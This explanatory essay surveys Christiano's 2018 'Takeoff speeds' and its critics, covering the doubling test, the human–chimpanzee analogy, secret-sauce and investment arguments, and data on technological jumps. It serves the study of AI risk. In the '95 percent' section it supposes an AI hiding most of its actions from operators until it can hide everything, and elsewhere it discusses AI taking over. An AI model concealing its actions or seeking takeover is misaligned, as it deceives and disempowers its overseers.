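# Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" and its arguments for continuous AI takeoff

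## What the essay claims and the argument it rests on

"Takeoff speeds" is an essay about how abruptly artificial intelligence will change the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published it on the blog The Sideways View on February 24, 2018. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano argues that by the time anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, weaker systems will already have transformed the economy and the balance of military power. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will go from limited effects to overwhelming power with little in between.

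Christiano expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI until growth runs away, and even his "slow" takeoff lasts only a few years. But he argues that the world will already be in upheaval by the time people make their decisions about AGI. In the fast takeoff he disputes, they would make those decisions in a world much like that of 2018, except that one group would be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

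### The debate behind the essay

Christiano's essay joined a debate that was ten years old. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky's case starts from the idea that an AI able to rewrite its own source code improves its own ability to make improvements, whereas people invent sciences and tools with brains that stay the same. He expected the AI's capability to stay flat if it was too weak to make useful changes to itself, and to grow explosively if it was above some threshold. In Hanson's summary, a single computer could go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

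Hanson answered with the story of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he then led a team to do that. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without having displaced anybody. Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better tools didn't change the toolmakers' brains.

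Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes Hanson as having passed "the gradualist torch" to Christiano, but Christiano shares only part of Hanson's view. Hanson expected AI to begin as uploaded human brains, and Christiano thinks many of Hanson's more detailed claims distract from the best part of the case for gradual takeoff. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

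Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote in the discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* that nobody should take the lack of a reply from Yudkowsky's side as agreement. Yudkowsky did not reply in full until September 2021, when he went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano in a chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published both, and most of the sharpest objections to the essay come from there.

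### The basic argument

Without its supporting material, the case for slow takeoff is short:

1. A worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI.
2. A slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world, both on economic growth and on military power.
3. So the world will change greatly before AGI arrives.

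Christiano says that this pattern has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. A nuclear chain reaction dies out below a critical point and grows rapidly above it, so there was a physical reason to expect a jump. Christiano writes that he would be pretty persuaded by an argument for fast takeoff that was anywhere near as strong, but that he hasn't found one.

The argument alone gives the order of events but not the time between them. Christiano estimates that AI able to raise world economic growth to, say, 50 percent a year should come before AI able to raise it to 100 percent, and that the gap is likely to be years rather than months or decades. He proposed a test to make this claim checkable.

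### The doubling test

Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete 4-year interval before the first 1-year interval in which it doubles. He expects this pattern at other scales too, such as an 8-year doubling before a 2-year doubling. Alexander puts the present doubling time at about 25 years. A 4-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a 1-year doubling requires 100 percent.

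The word "complete" means that the 4-year doubling has to finish before the 1-year doubling starts. A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano announced the essay, first thought the test was true by definition, because if output doubles in one year and never shrinks, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year, and those four years began earlier. Christiano agreed that he meant the two intervals not to overlap, which rules out this case.

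Growth is hyperbolic when each doubling takes less time than the one before. If successive doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, the 4-year doubling ends before the 1-year doubling begins, so growth meets the essay's definition of slow takeoff. If they take 16, 1.6 and 0.16 years, output still accelerates along a smooth curve, but no 4-year doubling ends before the first 1-year doubling begins, so this growth doesn't meet the definition.

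We can find the dividing line between the two by assuming that each doubling takes 1/r as long as the last. After a doubling of T years, the next ones take T/r years, T/r² years and so on, which add up to T/(r − 1) years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the curve approaches a singular point at which output would be infinite. Real output would depart from the curve before then, but the point is convenient to measure from. A doubling of T years begins Tr/(r − 1) years before the singular point and ends T/(r − 1) years before it.

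If each doubling of world output takes 1/r as long as the one before, the 4-year doubling ends 4/(r − 1) years before the singular point, and the 1-year doubling begins r/(r − 1) years before it. The essay's criterion for slow takeoff is met if the 4-year doubling ends no later than the 1-year doubling begins, which means r ≤ 4.

| r | 4-year doubling ends | 1-year doubling begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
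| 2 | 4 years before the singular point | 2 years before | passes, with 2 years to spare |
| 4 | 1.33 years before | 1.33 years before | passes exactly |
| 10 | 0.44 years before | 1.11 years before | fails |

Since r is also the factor by which the growth rate rises each time output doubles, a fast takeoff on this test is one in which every doubling of the economy more than quadruples its growth rate. Any pair of intervals with a ratio of four to one gives the same condition, so Christiano can add the line about 8 and 2 years without changing the claim.

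The algebra also shows that the test measures sharpness rather than discontinuity, since the curve with r = 10 has no break. Someone could therefore accept everything Christiano says about continuity and still expect a fast takeoff by his criterion.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff on this test from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, with nearly all of it in worlds close to the boundary. In his example, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1 unit, which raised the total from about 1 unit to 2. Ordinary growth in human output pushes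 that increase slightly past a doubling, so the example narrowly counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first 1-year doubling would start when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and world output would not have come close to doubling in the previous four years. Christiano thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year at the time, but he expected other factors to slow things down, chiefly that humans and AI produce more together than apart.

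AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked the estimates of gross world product as far back as they go and found two apparent failures of Christiano's test, but none since the first cities. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no earlier doubling on record in 24,000 years or less. The second case rests on very sparse data, and Christiano doubted the numbers in general. Even so, growth probably did fail the test before the first cities, and he conceded that he had been wrong to think his threshold lay beyond any plausible precedent.

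### Whether "slow" is the right word

Several of the essay's first readers objected to the term "slow takeoff". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days, according to AI Impacts' summary. By that standard Christiano's scenario is moderate. Some readers proposed saying "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or stating the expected number of years. Christiano replied that the durations don't apply cleanly, because if the economy doubles in 16 years, then 8, then 4, then 2, it's hard to say when the takeoff began. Tom Davidson, who built a model of this kind of takeoff, also considers "slow" a misnomer, as Alexander reports in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Alexander compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep.

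Christiano tried to make the awkward name work in his favor with the slogan that slower takeoff means faster progress, since he expects AI to have a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. The impact comes sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the big effects they predict may also be further from today. That seems right, and the slogan is best read as a claim that large effects come before superintelligence. The two men do disagree on the test itself. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, with no 4-year doubling along the way.

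### Ninety-five percent of the technology

Yudkowsky mainly attacks the claim that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. He argues that a precursor can contain 95 percent of the technology without having even 10 percent of the impact. He points out that no earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, and that no cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before it and did a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. He emphasizes the comparison between chimpanzees and humans most.

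He adds that the world has thresholds. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if regulators then take months or years to review it.

Bitcoin is a better example than Amazon because its use jumped. Amazon's market value reflects what one firm won from its competitors, and shoppers were not 90% worse off in the year before Amazon.

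The larger difficulty is that "slightly worse" can mean two things. It can mean having most of the ingredients of AGI. Systems like that will surely come first, but Yudkowsky's examples show that they might do very little. It can also mean performing almost as well as AGI. Those systems would have almost the same effect, but it's an open question whether any will exist for long before AGI does. Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear pile, at the University of Chicago, where an almost critical pile existed just an hour before the critical one.

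When pressed on this in 2021, Christiano said his claim was about performance, and that he had no strong view about precursors that contain 90 percent of the technology. He claimed that whatever the decisive system does, "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing". On this view, if the decisive system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would have set off the explosion. This position is clearer than the one in the essay, and the Bitcoin example doesn't refute it. But the argument now depends entirely on the earlier system appearing years before the decisive one. Christiano supports this with a claim about investment. He expects that if enough money goes into finding useful improvements, no large one will remain unused for long.

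### Who has to prove what

Near the end of the essay, Christiano considers the objection that the arguments for fast takeoff, though each weak alone, might be convincing together. He replies that each is "perfectly consistent" with continuous change and accelerating hyperbolic growth, so none of them undermines his hypothesis at all.

Yudkowsky responded by imagining a "mirror-universe essay" that takes fast takeoff as the default and shows that each argument for slow takeoff might fail. He called Christiano's essay "one very long filibuster" in favor of smooth progress. He thought it assumed smoothness from the start and fell back on that assumption whenever an opposing argument fell short of proof.

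Yudkowsky is right on the narrow logical point that evidence can be consistent with two hypotheses and still favour one of them. If human evolution looks more like what we would expect if intelligence comes in jumps, it should move a reader somewhat toward fast takeoff, even if proponents of continuous takeoff can also explain it. Several small updates like this can add up to a large one. Christiano's own 30 percent suggests that he didn't mean "at all" quite literally.

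One default can still be better than the other. Alexander compares the situation to a traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau. A cliff may be just out of view, but that hypothesis needs more positive evidence than the hypothesis that the slope continues. Even if the traveller has already met three cliffs, anyone who predicts a bigger one than any of those within the next mile still has the burden of proof. Yudkowsky grants that world output tends to return to its trend after a shock, but he denies that anything would push a sufficiently capable AI back onto that trend.

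There is also some choice about which historical trend to extend. According to a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, growth in world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, while output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. The modern record on its own points to steady growth and no takeoff. Christiano's default assumption of accelerating growth comes from the long record, which also contains the two ancient cases that fail his test. His prior is substantive and defensible, but it needed its own argument, and the essay gives very little.

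Most of the essay examines specific arguments for expecting a jump. One is that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees. Others are that AGI will come as a side effect of other work, that it depends on some undiscovered "secret sauce", that AI improves radically once it crosses a threshold of universality, and that understanding comes all at once. The remaining arguments are that AGI will spread much faster than earlier AI, that it will improve itself recursively, that scaling up a trained model will bring a sudden gain, and that output will jump when the last human leaves the process.

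## Humans, chimpanzees and the idea that AI is useless until it is general

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's and is wired somewhat differently, but it has the same main parts, and none of them looks like an extra module for engineering. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees have barely changed the world. If a small change in design made that much difference to apes, a small change might do the same for AI.

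This threatens the premise that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. If the slightly worse AGI is like a chimpanzee, it is close to useless, and the world stays ordinary until someone makes the last improvement, which might not take long. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI systems grow by a factor of three or four quite easily. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, roughly a thousandfold increase over GPT-2 in four years.

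The human leap took longer than the comparison suggests. As Vinding (2020) notes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, it came long after the human and chimpanzee lines split. The split was millions of years ago, people with modern brains have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and farming is only about 10,000 years old. So the brain can't account for the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees. Much of it must come from what people later built up and passed on to each other.

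### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepts that the example would count against him if evolution had mainly been selecting for technological ability, because it would suggest that tripling an AI's computing power and slightly adjusting its design could radically increase what it can do. But he argues that evolution was selecting for other things.

The problems a chimpanzee faces overlap only slightly with doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at those things could go unused for millions of years. Natural selection also doesn't favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. And it acts on individuals, while the big gains from intelligence went to groups. An ape gains almost nothing by passing on what it knows, even though a group of apes that did this could displace all its neighbors. Selection pressures also shift as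 animals and their surroundings change, so a trait that made no difference to survival can start to matter quite suddenly.

Christiano draws from this the general rule that things tend to improve smoothly when people are optimizing them, but can jump when nobody is. AI developers optimize for usefulness throughout, so usefulness should rise smoothly. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would then be very different from a chimpanzee, because its designers would have spent years making it useful. Christiano thought that having such a system in the world of 2018 would almost certainly be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

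Christiano adds that the prior probability of this story limits how much anyone can learn from the example. Suppose intelligence improves smoothly with better design, and let q be the probability that evolution would still have produced an abrupt human takeover, for the reasons above. Since no probability exceeds 1, the takeover is at most 1/q times as likely if intelligence comes in jumps as it is if intelligence improves smoothly. A reader who starts out 30 percent confident in jumps should therefore end up at most 46 percent confident if q is one half, and at most 81 percent confident if q is one tenth.

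Yudkowsky thinks q is low, since theories that explain away the few awkward data points usually deserve a low prior. But the short-sightedness of natural selection is standard biology, not something Christiano made up for this purpose, so a fairly high q is reasonable.

### The von Neumann version

A reader on LessWrong raised a harder case by comparing the average person with the great mathematician John von Neumann. Their brains are about the same size, but the average person is much worse at making technology. Christiano said his reply still applies but is weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technological ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

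The rest of his answer depends on why people differ in ability. If the cause is mostly harmful mutations, we learn very little from the spread, because damage can leave a brain anywhere between genius and coma. If some brains are better at one thing because they are worse at another, we learn about human psychology, but not much about AI unless the trade-off involves something like computing power. Christiano thought the differences were far too big to come from people making nearly the best use of slightly larger or smaller brains.

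Christiano then tried a comparison with running. Judging by the spread of times in one half-marathon, someone four standard deviations above the average runs about 50 percent faster. The land speed record for cars rose by about 50 percent six times between 1898 and 1964, from 40 to 450 miles per hour, and those steps took between 1 and 29 years. He had expected them to be further apart and admitted that the analogy now seemed to undermine his point. In chess, however, computers took a long time to cross the human range. He guessed that about half of human abilities spread over a large part of the possible range, so the von Neumann case, which he considered a weak argument, could at most double the odds of a jump.

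### Whether the target of selection matters

Yudkowsky's main answer doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans produced a brain that can also design a nuclear plant, by adding only a fairly small number of genes to an ape. He concludes that there must be places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

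*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a post responding to Christiano, makes a similar objection by picturing possible minds as points in a landscape that evolution crosses in small steps. If intelligence rose abruptly along the way, the landscape must have cliffs, and a method that always follows the steepest slope is more likely to reach one than a method that moves around for other reasons. A commenter replied that evolution started selecting for intelligence very late and then made fast but possibly continuous progress, so there may be no cliff. The supplement to Yudkowsky's own book describes ancestral brains as getting slightly bigger and slightly better, step by step, which fits the commenter's reading at least as well as it fits the idea of a cliff.

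Yudkowsky is right that a short path leads from ape-like minds to general ones, but its effect on takeoff depends on how capable AI already is when developers find it. Evolution reached it after hundreds of millions of years of improving vision, movement and social life, whereas developers who are looking for generality might find it while their systems are still poor at most things. Yudkowsky grants that generality should grow somewhat differently when people optimize for it, but he complains that Christiano never says how. That complaint seems fair. Christiano's reply weakens the evidence for a jump but offers little evidence for smooth progress.

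### Ngo's two questions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two questions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He put 50 percent on the claim that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent on the claim that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs.

Many animals do have culture in a loose sense. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* lists chimpanzees, killer whales and even a species of fish that learn techniques by watching others. But they don't seem to improve on what they inherit, generation after generation, until they have something no individual could have invented alone. Ngo considers three explanations for why only humans developed advanced cultural skills such as language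 and teaching:

- These skills aren't very useful to an animal whose other mental and social skills are below the human level (40 percent).
- Evolution doesn't select for them directly in such animals (45 percent).
- They are too complex for such animals to acquire (15 percent).

Christiano's argument depends on the explanation about selection. If instead culture only becomes useful near the human level, then usefulness rises abruptly there, and AI might follow the same course. If the skills are too complex for an animal without strong general abilities, an AI might also pick up important skills quickly once it has those abilities.

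Ngo supports the explanation about usefulness with an example about copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill is lost at the first bad copy, the expected length of the chain of copies, including the bad one, is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). At 90 percent accuracy the chain lasts 10 copies on average, and at 95 percent it lasts 20. A slightly better memory can therefore preserve an invention for twice as long, which gives others more time to improve it.

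*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* also reports simulations with a threshold in copying accuracy. When most individuals in the starting population learned from others, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once accuracy passed 85 percent. When most learning in the starting population was done alone, which is more plausible, the threshold rose to nearly 100 percent, although the model's assumptions were deliberately unfavorable to social learning and may exaggerate this rise.

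Some of this supports Christiano. Related models contain a "fitness valley", in which the first steps toward relying on culture do an individual more harm than good, even though later steps bring enormous benefits. A developer who knows about those benefits can deliberately work through the early steps, which natural selection can't do. So "not useful yet" and "not selected for" are harder to separate than Ngo's percentages suggest.

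AI also starts out past this threshold. Language models learn from human writing from the beginning, and developers can copy a trained model exactly. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* concedes that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs had some knowledge of both from the start.

Ngo's formula does apply to AI agents in a different way. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it makes its first mistake after about 1/(1 − p) steps. Going from 90 to 95 percent accuracy per step doubles the length of task it can get through. An agent can therefore become much more useful while its accuracy per step rises only slightly. But if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the length of task it can get through grows exponentially, without a jump. The research organization METR has measured roughly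 exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

### Overlooked and misspecified traits

Ngo bases his low answer to his second question on the history of AI. The field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969), and it could be overlooking something just as important now. Ngo also doubts that anyone would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example. If better ideas and more computing power multiply each other's effects, an idea discovered ten years late would produce a bigger jump because it would run on far larger machines.

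Developers might also know what they want but be unable to specify it. They could train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalize, as happened with GPT-3. That would put them in a position much like evolution's.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Ngo's post that Christiano's argument is about the target of optimization and has little to do with how good the optimizer is. If people were as dumb as evolution but kept judging AI systems by how useful they are, Shah would still expect continuous progress. As an example, he imagined studying physics for years and then needing abstract algebra for research on relativity. He would learn it unusually fast, and a graph of his algebra ability would show a sharp jump, because he hadn't been trying to learn algebra before. Ngo answered that "evolution wasn't optimizing for culture"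 and "evolution optimized badly for fitness" are two framings of the same facts, and that Christiano uses both.

Shah's point works well against the idea that clumsy developers would repeat evolution's jump, but less well against misspecification, where developers select for the wrong target. If they select for test scores rather than usefulness, then by Christiano's own rule usefulness can jump. Customers limit the gap between the two, since they won't keep paying for a system that only does well on tests.

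Another commenter combined Ngo's numbers and calculated that if Christiano needs a yes to both questions, he has a 15 percent chance of being right, which leaves 85 percent for Yudkowsky's argument. The 85 percent is unreliable because it treats the answers as independent, and Ngo thought they were closely related. Shah also pointed out that a yes to the question about chimpanzees could favor a fast takeoff, since it would mean that simple changes with huge effects exist. Ngo moved only slightly toward fast takeoff.

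### The universality threshold

A related argument is that AI will improve radically once it crosses a universality threshold, the supposed point at which a system is general enough to keep learning and improving without a fixed limit. Christiano thinks people find this persuasive because they picture weak AI as a human with a handicap that gradually shrinks. If that were accurate, AI would already be close to human in every other way when it became universal.

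Christiano expects AI designers to behave differently from evolution. If generality is very valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. He suspected that people could already have built a universal AI in 2018, one that could learn to reach any level of ability given enough time. He thought nobody had bothered because it would have been very slow.

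Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that the first general systems will be weak, but said that this doesn't settle how fast they will scale. If a lab builds one and then gives it 100 times as much computing power, nothing in Christiano's argument implies that it would take five years, rather than one, to become dangerous. An early general AI could also have strengths that early humans lacked, such as writing code or mastering Go after a day of playing against itself.

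The world passes the doubling test only if an AI is general enough to double output in four years, and those four years go by before anyone scales that AI, or a rival, into something decisive. Christiano's argument about universality doesn't show that there would be that much time, so he has to rely on his claim that heavy investment leaves no large improvement unused for long.

Christiano also discusses the idea that understanding "clicks". Because everything is connected to everything else, a mind might go quickly from understanding very little to understanding nearly everything. He wrote that he didn't yet understand this argument and wasn't sure there was anything in it. In Yudkowsky's version, evolution selected a core of overlapping skills for a few problems, and those skills turned out to work on many others. He added that many abilities seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.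 The supplement to Yudkowsky's book suggests that AI may now be missing one piece, such as long-term memory or continuous learning, and that something will click when a lab supplies it.

### Broad before reliable

Language models became broadly capable while they were still unreliable, and their abilities remain uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. At least one model had to get the original question in each family wrong for it to be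 included, so the test makes models look less reliable than they would on easy questions in general. Despite such errors, AI has reached gold-medal level at the world programming finals and helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Other tests from late 2026 show similar gaps. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions about basic visual perception, and on 16 percent of them, all eight models failed in all three runs. That figure excludes GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model added later, which came first outright in only 11 of the 21 abilities tested. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53 percent of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks to perception and just 5 percent to reasoning.

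Models do better than people on some other tasks. On questions in *FlowBench* (2026) that require judging a distance, GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6 percent of the time and people 71.3 percent, though they answered different subsets of the questions.

A human with a shrinking handicap wouldn't produce results like these. Christiano was right to reject that picture and to expect the first broad systems to be weak. The results are also some evidence against the idea that understanding clicks all at once, since a model can solve a problem and then fail a close variant of it. But most of these failures are in vision, so someone who holds that idea could say that understanding has already clicked for reasoning and that perception is lagging behind.

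The comparison with chimpanzees is most clearly wrong about how useful a partly general mind can be. Ngo mentions in a footnote that an animal has to be well-rounded to survive, whereas people can do whatever an AI can't. A model that miscounts coffee mugs can still write software, because someone else can count the mugs. So, contrary to the chimpanzee argument, AI can become valuable well before it is fully general, as Christiano's case for continuous takeoff requires.

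This doesn't rule out the possibility that AI lacks one last important ingredient. Uneven abilities are roughly what one would expect in that case, and supplying the ingredient could still make a large difference. The better people have learned to work around the gap, the smaller that difference will be. If developers already use notes and databases to make up for a model's lack of long-term memory, adding real long-term memory will help less.

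## The "secret sauce" of intelligence and competition for small improvements

A partly general AI can be useful, but one team might still find a large improvement that everyone else has missed. According to what Christiano calls the "secret sauce" argument, AI stays weak until one team discovers the missing insight and has powerful AI while its rivals have nothing close.

He answers that decisive single insights are historically rare, and that he sees no reason to expect AGI to depend on such an insight more than other technologies did. Past applications of AI, which relied relatively little on key insights, seem to him the closest comparison. He asked people who expect a fast takeoff for their best counterexamples, and Yudkowsky listed several (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Besides humans and nuclear weapons, they include the Wright brothers' airplane, AlphaGo, the transformer (the neural network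 design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicted protein shapes far better than specialists had expected.

Christiano's rough test is that research producing something worth far more than it cost counts against his view, though he allows for a tenfold return in an example picked because it worked well. He guessed that AlphaFold 2 wasn't worth much. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so he probably underrated its scientific value. He thought transformers helped significantly with existing tasks, but that the gain wasn't huge compared with the gains researchers were already getting from larger models and other improvements.

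### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) tried to count such leaps, since exchanging examples can't show how common they are. The researchers collected technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, found historical data on 38 trends, and measured each jump in years ahead of the earlier trend. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. They ignored jumps of less than ten years and called a jump robust if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend.

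| | All jumps over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust | Robust and over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 14 jumps in the last column came from ten events and supplied 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. An ordinary technology should show fewer jumps, since the researchers looked for trends that had them. Nuño Sempere, who tried to survey technologies without selecting them this way, still found jumps in 24 percent. Rohin Shah argued for a much lower starting estimate for AI, perhaps 5 percent. His reasons were that the field is 60 years old, nobody can point to a counterpart of the new physics behind nuclear weapons, and a jump near human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at any point in AI's development.

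Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found an average of 4.6 jumps in each trend that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in each of the others. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War shot shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was a poor weapon. This fits Christiano's rule that things improve smoothly when people are optimizing them. But Grace left open whether more effort makes a trend smoother, so the study doesn't confirm the rule.

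Airplanes fit this pattern less well. The Wright Flyer flew only a few hundred feet, so it wasn't much of a leap in usefulness. But airplanes got faster for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic, and the first one to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Steady progress in speed and range had produced a sudden improvement in something people very much wanted. People could have predicted this from the progress of airplanes, but not from that of ships alone.

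The study covered two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly that a single point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead. But the ten-year threshold, which would exclude even a jump worth nine years of AI progress, is very high for a debate about whether takeoff will include one 4-year doubling.

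### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano expects progress toward AGI to be continuous because people will see it coming and spend heavily on it, so they will find each small improvement soon after it becomes possible. If AGI instead came as a side effect of other work, it could appear as abruptly as human intelligence did. Yudkowsky agrees that AGI will come from a project that is trying to build it, because building it on purpose is easier than building it by accident. But he expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, far ahead of any commercial product.

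Christiano applies the same reasoning to the worry that one very large training run might bring a sudden gain. Before anyone can train a very powerful AI, he argues, someone else can train a slightly worse one. If training an AGI that could take over the world costs X, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending X/2 on one that could "merely radically transform the world", because the investor would have earned absurd profits for those six months.

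Suppose X is $100 billion. The earlier investor spends $50 billion and breaks even by earning $8.3 billion a month for the six months until the stronger system arrives. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so an AI that captured 1 percent of it would bring in over $500 billion in those six months, ten times what it cost. By the same logic, someone should have spent X/4 six months before that, and X/8 six months earlier still. We can keep going back until we reach a system too weak to earn back its cost in half a year.

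This produces a series of gradually improving systems, but it doesn't establish Christiano's 4-year doubling. At one step every six months, four years is eight steps, so a system that cost X/256, or about $390 million, would already have to be speeding up the world economy. The series would last longer if spending doubled more slowly, but nothing in the example implies that it will.

The example also assumes that an AI built with half the money would still be immensely useful, which rules out the kind of threshold that the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. It further assumes that investors know what kind of system to fund and that the owner can sell what it does. Yudkowsky objects that Christiano can make the first assumption only if the rest of the essay has refuted thresholds and explosive self-improvement. He also expects regulation to keep most precursors from earning much. He imagines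 a superhuman translator that makes somebody a lot of money for six months without doubling world output, after which everyone still dies.

### A secret off to one side

Yudkowsky's best objection is that investors may not know what to spend the money on. He borrows Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could discover but hardly anyone has. In his view, Christiano describes a world where AI has no secrets left. A trillion dollars could go into AI research, and the decisive system could still be "a weird prototype off to one side". The Wright Flyer accounted for a tiny share of spending on transport, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. When AlphaGo appeared, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with that much computing power was trying to build a similar system.

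Christiano thinks AlphaGo shows what happens when a large laboratory enters a field in which individual programmers had been setting the records. He said even that jump amounted to only a few years of progress. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a discussion that also included the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was still overestimating the jump. Christiano doesn't expect a repeat once a newcomer has to compete with an industry that has invested trillions. He said a rise in total research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view.

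This is a good answer for Go and for any improvement along a path many companies are already following, but it's less convincing for an approach nobody has tried. In another discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger imagined an algorithm that could match human scientific reasoning without much computing power. Whether one exists, he said, is "just a fact about the physical world", so competition can't change it. Christiano replies to this sort of point that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a big field people notice it and fund it well before it takes the lead. Observers would then see the new approach catching up with the old one, as they did with early automobiles and digital computers.

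Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, revived the secret-sauce argument in 2025. He thinks that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has discovered yet and which language models lack. Once a system based on it does anything impressive, he expects it to need at most about 30 person-years of further research before it far surpasses people at essentially everything. By his account, the forecast *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely sit undiscovered for years, though he names a few that did, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He asks people who expect smooth progress what would hold the new approach back through hundreds of person-years of work after it had already done impressive things.

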